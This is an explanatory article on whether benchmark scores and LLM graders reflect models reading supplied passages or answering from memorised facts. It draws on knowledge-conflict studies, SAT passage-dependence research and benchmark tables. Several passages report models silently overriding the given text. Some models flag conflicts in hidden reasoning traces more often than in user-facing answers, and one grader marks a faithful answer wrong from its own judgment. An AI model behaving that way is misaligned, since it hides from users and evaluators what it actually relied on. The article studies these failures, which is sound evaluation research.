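# Is Model-Based Evaluation Valid When Models Prefer Memorised Facts to the Passages They Are Given?

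## How can a correct answer hide the fact that a model did not use the passage?

A large language model learns from a very large body of text and then writes text in reply to a prompt. Researchers test these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Many benchmarks supply a document with each question and require the model to answer from it. Many also use a second language model to mark each answer by comparing it with one the benchmark lists as correct. Both practices assume that a model works from the text it is given. But models also memorise many facts during training, and when one of those facts is the answer, a model can get the question right without using the document.

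The problem is easiest to see when the passage is false. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave language models small sets of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and asked them to express each set in a sentence or two. The instructions told the models to use only the supplied information and to keep every number and date unchanged. The researchers had deliberately made some sets false by swapping in other names, places or dates. One set gave 2013 as the year of the Battle of White Mountain, which took place near Prague in 1620, but Meta's Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620.

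The model's answer, 1620, is historically correct but does not match the data it was given. The error was visible only because the researchers had supplied a false year. If they had supplied 1620, the same habit of writing down the familiar year would have matched the data and earned full marks for reading. The study found only a weak effect of this kind on average, so the case illustrates how a model can substitute a remembered fact for the supplied one but is little evidence of how often this happens.

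### Memory, passage and silent override

*Memory* here means the facts a model learned in training and can produce without seeing them in the prompt. Research papers call it parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The *passage* is the text the model receives with the question, whether a test writer chose it or a search system found it. Papers usually call it the context.

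A *context-memory conflict* arises when the passage contradicts what the model learned in training. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from contradictions between passages and inconsistencies within the model's memory. Test writers can create a context-memory conflict with a *counterfactual passage*, which they edit to state something false so that the answer in the passage differs from the one in the model's memory.

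A model can handle such a conflict openly. When Kochelka and colleagues supplied 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, Llama 4 Scout rejected the date because it fell before Kryl's birth. That output is also unfaithful to the data, but readers can see that there is a problem and check it. For White Mountain, the researchers describe only a substitution. Here, *silent override* means answering or grading from memory against the given text, with no notice in the output.

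Models often don't mention that a passage conflicts with what they remember. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions that five recent models could all answer correctly from memory, and added a document arguing for a wrong option. Each model had to write a short justification with its answer. Only about a third of the responses flagged the conflict, though every prompt contained one. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro mentioned it more often in their reasoning traces than in the justifications meant for the user. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its answer, and chat products often hide it. In another experiment, which used realistic writing tasks, models flagged the conflict in nearly every response when the false document was implausible, but in only about a quarter when it was highly plausible.

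Unlike in the White Mountain case, most responses that did not mention the conflict adopted the document's false claim. Responses that flagged the conflict tended to keep the memorised answer. The one-third figure is therefore good evidence that outputs seldom disclose a conflict, but it is a poor guide to how often models silently override the passage.

Judging these answers requires distinguishing truth from *faithfulness*, which is an answer's agreement with the given text, whether or not that text is true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) makes the same distinction, reserving "factuality" for agreement with world knowledge. Kochelka and colleagues applied it strictly. Their marking instructions include an example answer that gives the northernmost national park in the Czech Republic the name of Prague's main railway station building. The answer gets five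 out of five because it matches the data.

Faithfulness is a relation between the answer and the passage, so an answer can be faithful whether the model took it from the passage or from memory. This matters for *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and gives the model what it finds, along with the user's question. Companies use RAG for search, customer support and medical questions, largely so that answers will rest on documents that someone can check. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out that this relies on the assumption that if the output is consistent with the document, the document must have determined the output. The inference fails when the model was trained on the same document, which is common because search collections often cover the same sources as training data.

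### The tested model and the grader

Memory can affect an evaluation at two points. One is the *tested model*, whose ability the evaluation is meant to measure. If it answers from memory, its score no longer reflects how well it reads.

The *grader* is a model that marks another model's answers; papers often call it an LLM judge. Evaluators use graders because free-text answers are hard to mark mechanically: "1620" and "late in 1620, outside Prague" share few words and may both deserve a mark. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, write the procedure as a function,

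v = LLM(q, r, c),

where q is the question, r the *reference answer* (the answer the grader is told to treat as correct), c the candidate answer from the tested model, and v the verdict. The grader's job is to compare c with r. Whether r is true does not come into it.

A grader model also works from a supplied text that may conflict with what it has memorised. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) compare grading to the tasks in their study where a model must answer from a supplied passage alone, and they give an example of grading going wrong. A doctored passage claimed that most sudden tooth pain needs no dentist and recommended honey with vinegar, sandpaper and a few drops of motor oil. The question was whether one can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes." The tested model repeated the passage, including its claim that most tooth pain can be handled at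 home. GPT-4o, acting as grader, acknowledged that claim but still marked the response incorrect because the remedies were dangerous. That objection is sound dental advice, but it is irrelevant to whether the response matched the reference answer.

Here the grader relied on its memory and penalised a tested model that had done what the task required. Lee and colleagues likewise found graders rejecting candidate answers that match the reference. The opposite error is harder to notice. Suppose the passage and the reference answer both date White Mountain to 2013, but the tested model answers 1620 from memory and the grader also marks from memory. The grader passes the answer, so a failure to use the passage is recorded as a success, and the agreement between the two models makes the result look more reliable than it is.

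### Which answers reveal their source

We can tell from an answer whether a model used the passage or its memory only when the two disagree. The table below shows this for two hypothetical models asked for the date of the Battle of White Mountain. The model in the top row remembers the right year, and the one in the bottom row misremembers it as 1618.

| | Passage agrees with memory | Passage contradicts memory |
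|---|---|---|
| Memory is right (1620) | Passage has 1620. Both sources lead to 1620, so the answer cannot show which one the model used. | Passage has 2013. An answer of 1620 points to memory, 2013 to the passage. |
| Memory is wrong (1618) | Passage has 1618. Both sources lead to 1618, so the answer cannot show which one the model used. | Passage has 1620. An answer of 1618 points to memory, 1620 to the passage. |

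An answer shows whether the model used the passage or its memory only when the two disagree, regardless of which is true. The answer 1620 is therefore evidence that the model used the passage in the bottom-right cell, evidence that it relied on memory instead in the top-right cell, and evidence of neither in the top-left cell. A capable model given a true passage about a well-documented subject will be in the top-left cell. One way to find out how many questions fall there is to ask them again without the passage. This gives the *closed-book accuracy*, which can be compared with the *open-book accuracy*, the share correct with the passage supplied.

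The bottom-left cell includes cases where a search system retrieves an outdated web page that was also in the training data. The model repeats the page's error, and checking the answer against the page does not reveal it.

Researchers use the case in the right-hand column to test whether an answer came from the context or from memory. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), each prompt contains a statement that contradicts the model's memory, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, followed by the same sentence for the model to complete. The researchers attribute the answer "Italy" to the context and "France" to memory. They leave any other answer undefined, which is sensible because a model can also misread or guess.

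In the table, an answer of 1620 when the passage gives 2013 shows that the model used the memorised year, but not that it ignored the passage. With Kryl's album, the model had plainly processed the date it rejected. The table also applies only if we know what the model has memorised, which researchers have to establish in practice. Sun and colleagues count something as part of a model's memory only if the model gives the same answer under several wordings of the question and rejects the alternative, and they treat the result as a conservative lower bound. For some questions the model will have no relevant memory, and a correct answer then suggests that it used the passage, or that it guessed correctly if the format allows guessing.

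Context attribution methods try to show whether a model used the passage by scoring how much each part of the prompt contributed to the answer, mostly by measuring what changes when that part is removed. If the model has already memorised the fact, removing the supporting text changes nothing, so the text scores close to zero, as if it were irrelevant. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested this in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. They trained models on a known corpus, so that they controlled what the models could memorise, and then built prompts that mixed text from that corpus with text the models had never seen. None of the four attribution methods they adapted could reliably separate the two sources.

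Yu and colleagues compared models' internal activations with and without the document. They used Wikipedia passages from before March 2017, which the models had probably seen in training, and passages from after February 2018 as the unseen group. Across nine model variants, a classifier based mainly on the internal differences distinguished the two groups with an average AUC of 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Features of the output text and next-word probabilities gave an AUC of only 0.58. The labels are imprecise because models of this generation probably also trained on plenty of text from after 2018. The classifier detects familiarity with a document. Yu and colleagues state that it cannot establish which source an individual answer came from, because a model may well still read a document it has seen before.

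### What a valid score has to mean

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. For benchmarks, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as how well a score supports claims about the target phenomenon, so validity depends on the claim as well as the score. Of the 445 benchmark papers reviewed, 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) adds that a claim needs stronger evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured. Stanford HAI's guide for policymakers, *Validating Claims About AI*, gives the example of a model that succeeds on a set of olympiad problems. This supports a claim about olympiad problems, but a claim of expert-level mathematical reasoning needs further evidence.

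It is easy to confuse the claim that a model gives right answers when it has a relevant passage with the claim that it reads the passage. Open-book accuracy directly supports the first claim, at least for questions like those in the test, and it hardly matters there where the answers come from. But it can be almost no evidence for the second. For example, a model might answer 70 of 100 questions correctly with no passage and 90 with it. Luck aside, at least 20 of the 90 correct answers came from the passage, because the model could not give them without it. It may have read the rest in the passage or remembered them, so based on these two scores, the number of answers it took from the passage could be anything from 20 to 90.

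Bean and colleagues advise designers to measure only the phenomenon they intend to measure. Where a task also requires other world knowledge, they recommend testing that knowledge separately and adjusting the scores. Their concern is with models that lose marks because they lack a background fact. In a reading test, the scores must also be adjusted for marks that a model gains from background facts rather than from reading the passage.

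A grader may agree with human markers on nearly every item of an ordinary test, where the reference answers are true and match the facts it has memorised. This agreement is evidence that the grader gives the right verdicts on such tests, but only weak evidence that it compares answers with the reference, because it could reach the same verdicts from memory.

How much this matters depends on what the score is for. Someone choosing a model to answer general-knowledge questions may not care where the answers come from. But if the model will work from this month's price list, a private contract or a newly revised medical guideline, the buyer needs evidence that it uses the text it is given, because it has probably memorised an outdated answer or none at all.

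## How much of a reading test can be answered without the passage?

Psychologists gave students reading-test questions without the passages decades before computer scientists did the same with language models. The psychologists disagreed about what the result meant.

### The SAT dispute

The reading section of the SAT, an American college admissions test, gave students passages followed by multiple-choice questions with five options each, so blind guessing would earn about 20%. In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) found in two experiments with 197 college students that they scored well above chance without the passages. Students with higher verbal SAT scores did better without the passages, and the questions that were hard for ordinary test-takers tended to be hard without the passage too. Katz and colleagues concluded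 that performance depends substantially on factors unrelated to understanding the passages.

In a follow-up that Katz and Lautenschlager published in 1994, students without the passages answered 36% of the questions correctly on the existing SAT and 43% on a revised version. These figures come from the *Selected Annotated Bibliography on The SAT* (2002) by FairTest, a group that campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests.

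Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, studied how students answer the revised test's questions without the passages. They gave the questions alone to verbally able students in eight secondary schools and then asked about their strategies. According to Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, they compared 350 students with 10,000 others who had taken the test with the passages in an earlier trial. The students without passages beat chance but did worse than the others, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions. The two groups were not matched, and if the 350 were more able than the 10,000, the comparison understates how much the passages helped.

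The best-known defence of the SAT is Freedle and Kostin's *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?* (1994). They tested how well 46 features of the passages and 19 of the questions predicted how many students got each question right. The passage features explained much of the variation in difficulty, sometimes more than half, and the question features explained little. It would be odd for the passage features to predict difficulty so well if students were ignoring the passages. According to Sorrells and Britton's *An Improved Measure Of Reading Skill* (1997), Freedle and Kostin concluded that students can answer many questions without the passage but are unlikely to do so in a real exam, where they have it.

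Katz's group replied in *The SAT Reading Task in Question* (1995) that their more important finding was the high correlation between performance with and without the passages. They also noted that Freedle and Kostin had only assumed that the question features measured the non-passage factors. This assumption is doubtful because a passage about an obscure subject will tend to have obscure questions, which are harder even for someone who never sees the passage. The regression would attribute that difficulty to the passage. Katz and Lautenschlager (2001), in *The Contribution of Passage and No-Passage Factors to Item Performance*, avoided the assumption by separating passage and non-passage factors experimentally. In their analysis, the non-passage factors accounted for more than half of the total variation in difficulty.

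None of this shows that students don't read the passage when they have it. Someone with a large vocabulary and wide general knowledge will do well with or without the passage, which is enough to produce a high correlation even if they read it carefully when it is there. Freedle and Kostin were right that what students can do without the passage is different from what they do with it.

But Katz's group did not need to show that students skip the passages, because a correct answer that a student could have given without the passage is weak evidence of reading, just as it is for a model. The defence therefore explains how students behave better than it explains what their scores measure.

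In the Roanoke Times article *READING PART/ GUESSERS MAY DO OK ON SAT TEST* (1991), Lawrence Hecht, the College Board's senior scientist, instead described reading comprehension as a broad skill that includes getting meaning from the wording of the questions and answers. On that definition, working out an answer without the passage is a kind of reading. It is reasonable for a college to want to measure this skill, but most people who test a language model with a document are not trying to measure it.

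### The same check on machine benchmarks

By 2018 researchers had published many reading benchmarks, often without reporting how well a model could do if it ignored the passage or the question. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tested five of them. To make a question-only version of a benchmark, they replaced each passage with an unrelated or scrambled one. To make a passage-only version, they shuffled the questions but kept each passage paired with its correct answer. They then compared the accuracy of three neural network designs of the period on these versions and on the original.

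| Benchmark | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing prepositions | 55.2% | 56.9% | 30.1% |
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (F1 score) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The Children's Book Test gives 20 sentences of a story and asks for a word missing from the 21st. The story did not help with prepositions, which is not very surprising, since grammar and common phrases often determine which preposition fits. For other kinds of word, one of the networks often did about as well with only the last sentence of the story as with all 20.

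The passage-only column shows that models can often find the answer without seeing the question. A closed-book test would miss this fault because it withholds the passage. In Who-did-What, the model has to fill in a person's name using a news article, and it scored 52.2% without the question. A model can do this if the answer is usually a prominent name in the article. On the fifth benchmark, a set of 20 artificial reasoning tasks called bAbI, passage-only models scored above 50% on 14 tasks.

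CNN and SQuAD were much harder to answer without the passage. CNN replaces the names in its news stories with anonymous labels, so a model cannot use what it has learned about particular people. Kaushik and Lipton suspected that models were using such knowledge on Who-did-What, which keeps the real names. SQuAD has questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and the model must pick out the words that answer them. Its F1 score of 4.0 is close to zero, even though F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words.

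The SQuAD result was sound for the models of the time, which could only select words from the passage. A modern language model can write an answer from memory. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, asked three such models the questions from six datasets without the passages, to find wrong answers that contradicted the passage. They removed the correct answers, then any others that did not contradict the passage, such as those too vague to mark as correct. Closed-book accuracy therefore cannot have been higher than the share they removed.

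| Dataset | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| HotpotQA | 31% | 35% | 43% |
| SQuAD | 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Natural Questions | 46% | 49% | 61% |
| TriviaQA | 67% | 73% | 85% |
| SearchQA | 72% | 76% | 86% |

These are upper limits, and the true figures are lower by an unknown amount. The limits vary widely between datasets. Mixtral could have known at most 22% of the answers in NewsQA, which asks about the details of news stories, and at most 85% of those in TriviaQA. Mixtral, the largest of the three models, also has a higher limit than the other two on every dataset. Closed-book accuracy therefore depends on both the model and the test, and a few years after a benchmark is released, newer models may no longer need to read its passages.

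### What recent models can answer with no passage

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, measured how accurately three models released in 2025 answer questions with and without the passage, using datasets that researchers commonly use to test RAG systems. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA have "multi-hop" questions, which require combining facts from more than one document, such as finding who directed a film and then where that person was born. QASC has multiple-choice science questions that also require combining two facts. Each cell below gives the closed-book accuracy and then the open-book accuracy when the model received exactly the documents that contain the answer.

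| Dataset | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (74 questions) | 50%, 84% | 46%, 93% | 31%, 81% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (70 questions) | 63%, 83% | 39%, 93% | 40%, 81% |
| QASC (100 questions) | 75%, 93% | 82%, 99% | 77%, 98% |

On QASC, the models answered at least three quarters of the questions correctly without the documents, and having them raised scores by only about 20 points. The documents mattered more on HotpotQA, but GPT-5 still answered half of the questions without them.

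The samples are small. With 74 questions, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the table doesn't reliably show which model remembers most. It does show that a large part of the score on these tests doesn't depend on the documents. It doesn't cover tests built on private or very recent documents.

### Why a model can answer without the passage

A high closed-book score can have three quite different causes, and they have different consequences for anyone using the test.

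The model may have general knowledge of the subject, learned from an encyclopedia, a textbook or a news site. It would then probably do as well on a new question about the same fact, so the score is evidence of the model's knowledge but not of its reading.

A model may also have seen the test itself, since benchmarks are public and their questions and answers can end up in training data. A fixed benchmark gets easier to answer from memory as developers train new models on text that includes it, which Liu and colleagues call "benchmark aging". A leaked answer is less useful than general knowledge because it may help the model only on that one question.

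These two causes are hard to distinguish from the score alone. Liu and colleagues quote a question about the nationality of the lead singer of the Hurlingham Reggae Band, which the model correctly answered as "Italian-Scottish" without any documents. The model could have learned this obscure fact from a web page about the singer or from the dataset. If accuracy dropped on newly written questions about equally obscure facts, leakage would be the likelier explanation for the original score.

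The third cause is that some options in a multiple-choice test are more plausible than others, which can give away the answer. Sorrells and Britton describe a 1995 study in which Katz and Lautenschlager found that students without the passage favoured the correct option over the incorrect ones on more than 60% of the questions. If the passage were necessary, the incorrect options should have seemed at least as plausible as the correct one.

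Other questions can also contain clues. Powers and Wilson's students most often said they chose answers consistent with the other questions, or pieced together the theme of the missing passage from the whole set. Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, found that students without the passage got a larger share right when they saw more questions from the same set. They argued that this inflates the scores in Katz's experiments, making them weaker evidence against the SAT. However, these clues can only be part of the explanation. FairTest's bibliography describes a 1991 experiment in which Katz and colleagues mixed up the questions to make such clues harder to use. The students' scores did not fall significantly and were still above chance.

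The same thing could happen to a language model if an evaluator puts all the questions about a document into one prompt. Asking them one at a time prevents this. An evaluator can find out how much the answer options help by removing them and having the model write its own answer, but this also makes the task harder for a model that knows the fact.

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, trained a small language model on about 100,000 questions from English exams for Chinese students, without the passages. It scored 59.1% on new questions from the same exams, where chance is 25% and a model trained with the passages scored 86.8%. They attribute the result to world knowledge, which surely explains part of it. But a model trained on so many exam questions could also learn how examiners tend to word a correct option, and the experiment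 can't separate the two effects.

The passage-free model scored exactly 50%, no better than chance, on a dataset of speeches for or against controversial proposals, where it had to say which side the speaker was on. Knowing about the topic doesn't help with this task, because the dataset includes equal numbers of speeches on both sides of each topic. The model's accuracy on the exam questions was high partly because of how people had written them, and wouldn't necessarily carry over to a test with a different design.

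### Separating reading from memory in a score

If we know a model's closed-book accuracy, we can estimate how well it reads on the questions where it needs to. Let *S* be its open-book accuracy and *m* the share of questions that it can answer from memory, and assume for now that closed-book accuracy measures *m* exactly. Let *r* be the share of the remaining questions that it gets right when it has the passage. (This *r* is a success rate and has nothing to do with the reference answer in the grading function above.)

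The questions fall into two groups. The model knows the answers to a share *m* and gets all of these right. It doesn't know the answers to the other 1 − *m*, and gets a fraction *r* of them right by reading. Adding the two gives

S = m + (1 − m)r.

Suppose one model can answer 75% of the questions without the passage, and 40% of the rest with it. Its score is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.85. Another can answer only 25% without the passage, but 80% of the rest with it, so it scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85. The scores are equal, but when the models need the passage to answer a question, the second succeeds twice as often. A company that wants a model to answer questions about its internal documents should choose the second.

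Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of *r* from the two accuracies:

r = (S − m) / (1 − m).

Ranking by *r* instead of open-book accuracy reverses the order of two models in Liu and colleagues' results on 2WikiMultihopQA. GPT-5 has a slightly higher open-book accuracy than Gemini 2.5 Flash, 83% against 81%, but it also answered more questions correctly without the documents. With the documents, GPT-5 got 14 of the 26 questions it had missed without them, so its *r* is about 54%. Gemini got 29 of 42, or about 69%. With so few questions, the difference could easily be chance, so the example shows that the two rankings can disagree in real data, but not that Gemini is the better reader.

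Memory also shrinks the measured differences between search systems. If two RAG systems use the same model, *m* is the same for both, so the difference in *S* is the difference in *r* multiplied by 1 − *m*. When the model knows half of the answers, a 10-point difference in *r* becomes a 5-point difference in *S*. Liu and colleagues tested four retrieval systems with GPT-5 on HotpotQA, and the scores were all within 3 points. When they replaced the names in the questions and documents with unfamiliar ones, so that GPT-5 could answer only about 1% from memory, the scores ranged from 30% to 47%.

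That is a bigger change than the formula predicts. A spread of about 18 points should have shrunk to 9 on the original questions, not to 3. The effect was also weaker for the other two models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the four systems were 9 points apart on the original questions and 11 points apart on the new ones. The bunching probably comes partly from memory and partly from chance and differences between the two sets of questions.

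The formula's assumptions are never exactly true. One is that the model knew every answer it got right closed-book, when some were lucky guesses. On the revised SAT, which has five options per question, students get 43% right without the passage. They could reach that score by knowing about 29% of the answers and guessing blindly on the rest. HotpotQA doesn't list options, but some of its questions ask which of two things came first, and a guess will be right half the time.

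Guessing distorts the estimate of *r* less than one might expect. Let *g* be the chance that a guess is right and *p* the share of unknown answers that the model really finds in the passage. Without the passage, the model gets a question wrong only if it doesn't know the answer and guesses wrong, so its error rate is (1 − m)(1 − g). With the passage, it must also fail to find the answer there, so its error rate is (1 − m)(1 − p)(1 − g). Dividing the second by the first leaves 1 − *p*. So if we put the raw closed-book accuracy into the formula in place of *m*, lucky guesses cancel out and the formula gives *p*, the quantity we wanted.

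The cancellation works only if the model guesses equally often and equally well with and without the passage. Many models say "I don't know" when they have no passage but commit to an answer when they have one. The open-book score then includes lucky guesses that the closed-book score doesn't, so the formula overstates how much reading the passage helped.

Partial knowledge is harder to correct for. A model that knows who directed a film but not where the director was born will fail a two-step question without the documents. With them, it only has to find the birthplace, but the formula counts a correct answer as a complete success at reading. Some evidence suggests that this matters. GPT-5's estimated *r* on the original HotpotQA questions is 68%, but when Liu and colleagues gave it the right documents for the questions with unfamiliar names, it answered only 43% correctly. Either the changes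 made the questions harder, which the researchers tried to prevent, or the model's background knowledge had been helping it with the originals.

The formula also assumes that a model never loses an answer it already knew. But extra text can distract a model, and Liu and colleagues mention that accuracy sometimes fell even though the search system had returned the right paragraphs. Suppose the passage causes the model above with *m* = 0.75 and a score of 0.85 to miss one in 25 of the questions it knew. Those questions now contribute 0.72 to the score instead of 0.75, so reading must have contributed 0.13, and *r* is 52% rather than 40%. For the model with *m* = 0.25, the same rate of loss raises *r* only from 80% to about 81%. The estimate is therefore least reliable on tests where the model can answer most of the questions from memory. If the passage contradicts what the model remembers,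 the formula doesn't apply, because a model that sticks to its memory will then get the question wrong.

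## When the passage contradicts memory, which does the model follow?

To find out whether a model follows the passage or its memory, researchers have to make the two disagree, because a true passage on a familiar subject leads to the same answer as memory. In some experiments the models stick to what they remember, and in others they accept nearly everything they read. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in how the experiments work.

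### The conflict experiment

In the basic experiment, researchers first find the model's memorised answer to a question, usually by asking the question without a passage. They then ask it again with a passage that supports a different answer, and count how often the model gives its original answer, the passage's answer, or neither.

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) summarised these counts in a *memorisation ratio*,

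M = p_o / (p_o + p_s),

where p_o is the share of original answers and p_s the share of substitutes. The ratio is 0 if the model never goes back to its original answer and 1 if it never adopts the substitute.

*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) summarises an experiment in which the model gave the original answer 17% of the time and the substitute from the passage 47% of the time. The original answer's share of those two is 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.47), or about 27%. This ratio ignores the 36% of answers that were neither. It would be the same for a model that gave the original answer 27% of the time and the substitute 73% of the time, although that model followed the passage far more often. For a reading test, the share of substitutes among all answers is more useful.

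When an answer is counted as "neither", the model may have misread the passage, or it may have given one of the two answers in different words, since both studies required an exact match. Some altered passages are also confusing. When Longpre and colleagues asked people to mark the answer in a sample of altered passages, people chose the substitute 82% of the time. In unaltered passages, they chose the original answer 91% of the time.

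These two studies also simplified the first step by keeping the questions that the model answered correctly with the unaltered passage, instead of asking them without a passage. The model could answer some of those only by reading, so it had no remembered answer to go back to. Suppose the model in the example had memorised half of the facts and always followed the passage on the rest. Leaving aside the "neither" answers, it would then have stuck to its memory on more than half of the facts it had memorised, even though the ratio is only 27%.

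### Why the early results seem to clash

Longpre and colleagues wrote a program that found questions whose answer was a name, a date or a number, then replaced every mention of that answer in the passage with another of the same kind. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

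They tested T5, a Google language model, after training it further on one of two question sets. With Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the model rarely gave the substitute answer more than half of the time, and it returned to the original answer in up to 20% of cases. With NewsQA, it returned to the original in up to 75% of cases. It did this most often on questions from its training data or similar ones.

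Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a system that can read up to 100 retrieved passages at once. When they replaced the answer in every passage, the model almost never answered from memory. The table shows their results on Natural Questions, with the share of "neither" answers worked out from the other two shares.

| Passages per question in training | Passages per question in the test | Original answer | Substitute | Neither | Memorisation ratio |
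|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.1% | 61.1% | 28.8% | 14.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 3.0% | 69.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 5 | 2.7% | 53.1% | 44.2% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.1% | 71.3% | 27.6% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 2.4% | 64.5% | 33.1% | 3.6% |

The model relied less on memory because it was trained with 100 passages, not because it had 100 passages at test time. In the table, it fell back on memory even less when the test gave it only one. A single retrieved passage contained the answer only about half of the time, so a model trained with one passage often had to rely on memory. A set of 100 contained the answer 89% of the time, so copying from the text usually worked. The pattern was similar on TriviaQA, where the ratio fell from 34.8% to 8.5%.

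The table also shows that a low ratio does not guarantee faithful reading. The model trained and tested with five passages has a ratio of only 4.8%, but it gave the substitute barely more than half the time.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the altered passages themselves were the problem. Swapping one name can leave a passage that makes little sense, which is some reason for a model not to follow it. According to Kortukov and colleagues, Xie's group instead had a language model write the false evidence. In one passage, Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, and the supporting details include a government website and a royal palace. Models changed their answers more often when the evidence looked realistic. When given evidence for both answers, they often chose the one that matched their memory. Chen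 and colleagues saw the same preference when they altered only some of the passages.

Kortukov and colleagues reversed the experiment, using real, true passages to correct models that had given a wrong answer from memory. Across six datasets, the models kept the wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. These figures are probably too low, because an answer counted as kept only if it matched the earlier wording exactly. About another 21% of the answers were wrong but not identical to the earlier one, and some of those may have been the old answer in new words.

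When the models did keep a wrong answer, that answer often appeared somewhere in the passage. According to one passage, Coldplay headlined the Super Bowl 50 halftime show, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. Asked for the main performer, the model answered Beyoncé both without the passage and with it. Depending on the dataset, Llama 2 7B was 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep its original answer if that answer appeared in the passage.

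The researchers then added the old answer to the prompt, after the words "Unrelated text". On SQuAD, this raised the share of wrong answers that Llama 2 7B kept, from 0.4% to 12.0%. Some of this increase may be ordinary distraction, since any plausible wrong name might have a similar effect. Hiding the old answer where it appeared in the passage had a much smaller effect, of less than two points, and the models mostly switched to a different wrong answer. So these errors come partly from memory and partly from poor reading.

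In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tries to reconcile these findings by attributing the gap between Longpre's results and Xie's to the quality of the passages. The paper reports that Xie's models followed the passage about 96% of the time and that Longpre's ignored it about 47% of the time. But the second figure conflicts with Chen's summary, in which 47% of answers *followed* the passage and only 17% kept the original. The gap is real but probably smaller than the paper suggests.

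Passage quality also can't explain Chen's results, because that study used the same crude swaps as Longpre's and still found very little reliance on memory. Training is the better explanation. Kortukov's low figures have another likely cause. The models had got all of those questions wrong, and a wrong answer is often a guess that a model gives up easily. Jeripity Venkata found some support for this in Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. When the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer and then contradicted it, the model followed the contradiction 83% of the time if its answer had been wrong, but only 57% if it had been right. The other four models tested showed little or no difference.

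Kortukov's version is the most relevant to someone running a RAG system, because retrieval is usually meant to correct or extend what a model knows. Augenstein (2025) reports similar evidence in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, using a collection of real documents for checking claims. The retrieved text rarely conflicted with memory, and artificial datasets exaggerated how often models reject what they read. The weak average effect that Kochelka and colleagues found, with invented errors in real data, also fits this pattern.

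The artificial tests are still useful even though conflicts are rare. A document that gives a revised drug guideline or a changed price can contradict the model's memory, and it may matter more than many passages that agree with that memory.

### What FaithEval measured

The early studies mostly tested models that are now obsolete. In *FaithEval*, a benchmark of how well models stick to a given text, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) found a large effect in the leading models of that year. One of the benchmark's three parts uses about 1,000 school-level multiple-choice science questions. For each question, a language model wrote several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong answer, such as that wood is magnetic. The researchers instructed the tested models to answer using only the passage.

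Without a passage, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly. When it was given a false passage and scored on whether it chose the passage's answer, its accuracy was 47.5%. People scored 95% on a sample, so the passages were clear enough. GPT-4o gave nearly all of the true answers without a passage, so most of its errors with the false passage were probably those same answers. Accuracy alone can't confirm this, because the questions had up to five options and some errors could have been other wrong choices.

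The stronger models of the time often did worse. In the scores collected in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo got 41.2%, while Microsoft's much smaller Phi-3-mini got 75.7%. The smaller Llama 3.1 model beat the larger one by 68.5% to 55.2%. There were exceptions, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 73.9%. The small models may have done better because they had memorised the facts less firmly or were less likely to challenge a strange claim, so these scores don't show that they were better at reading in general.

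These scores are now out of date, and later uses of FaithEval don't replace them. *Thomson* (2026) applies the benchmark with legal work in mind but uses only the other two parts. One tests whether a model can identify when the passage lacks the answer, and the other tests whether it can detect when two documents disagree.

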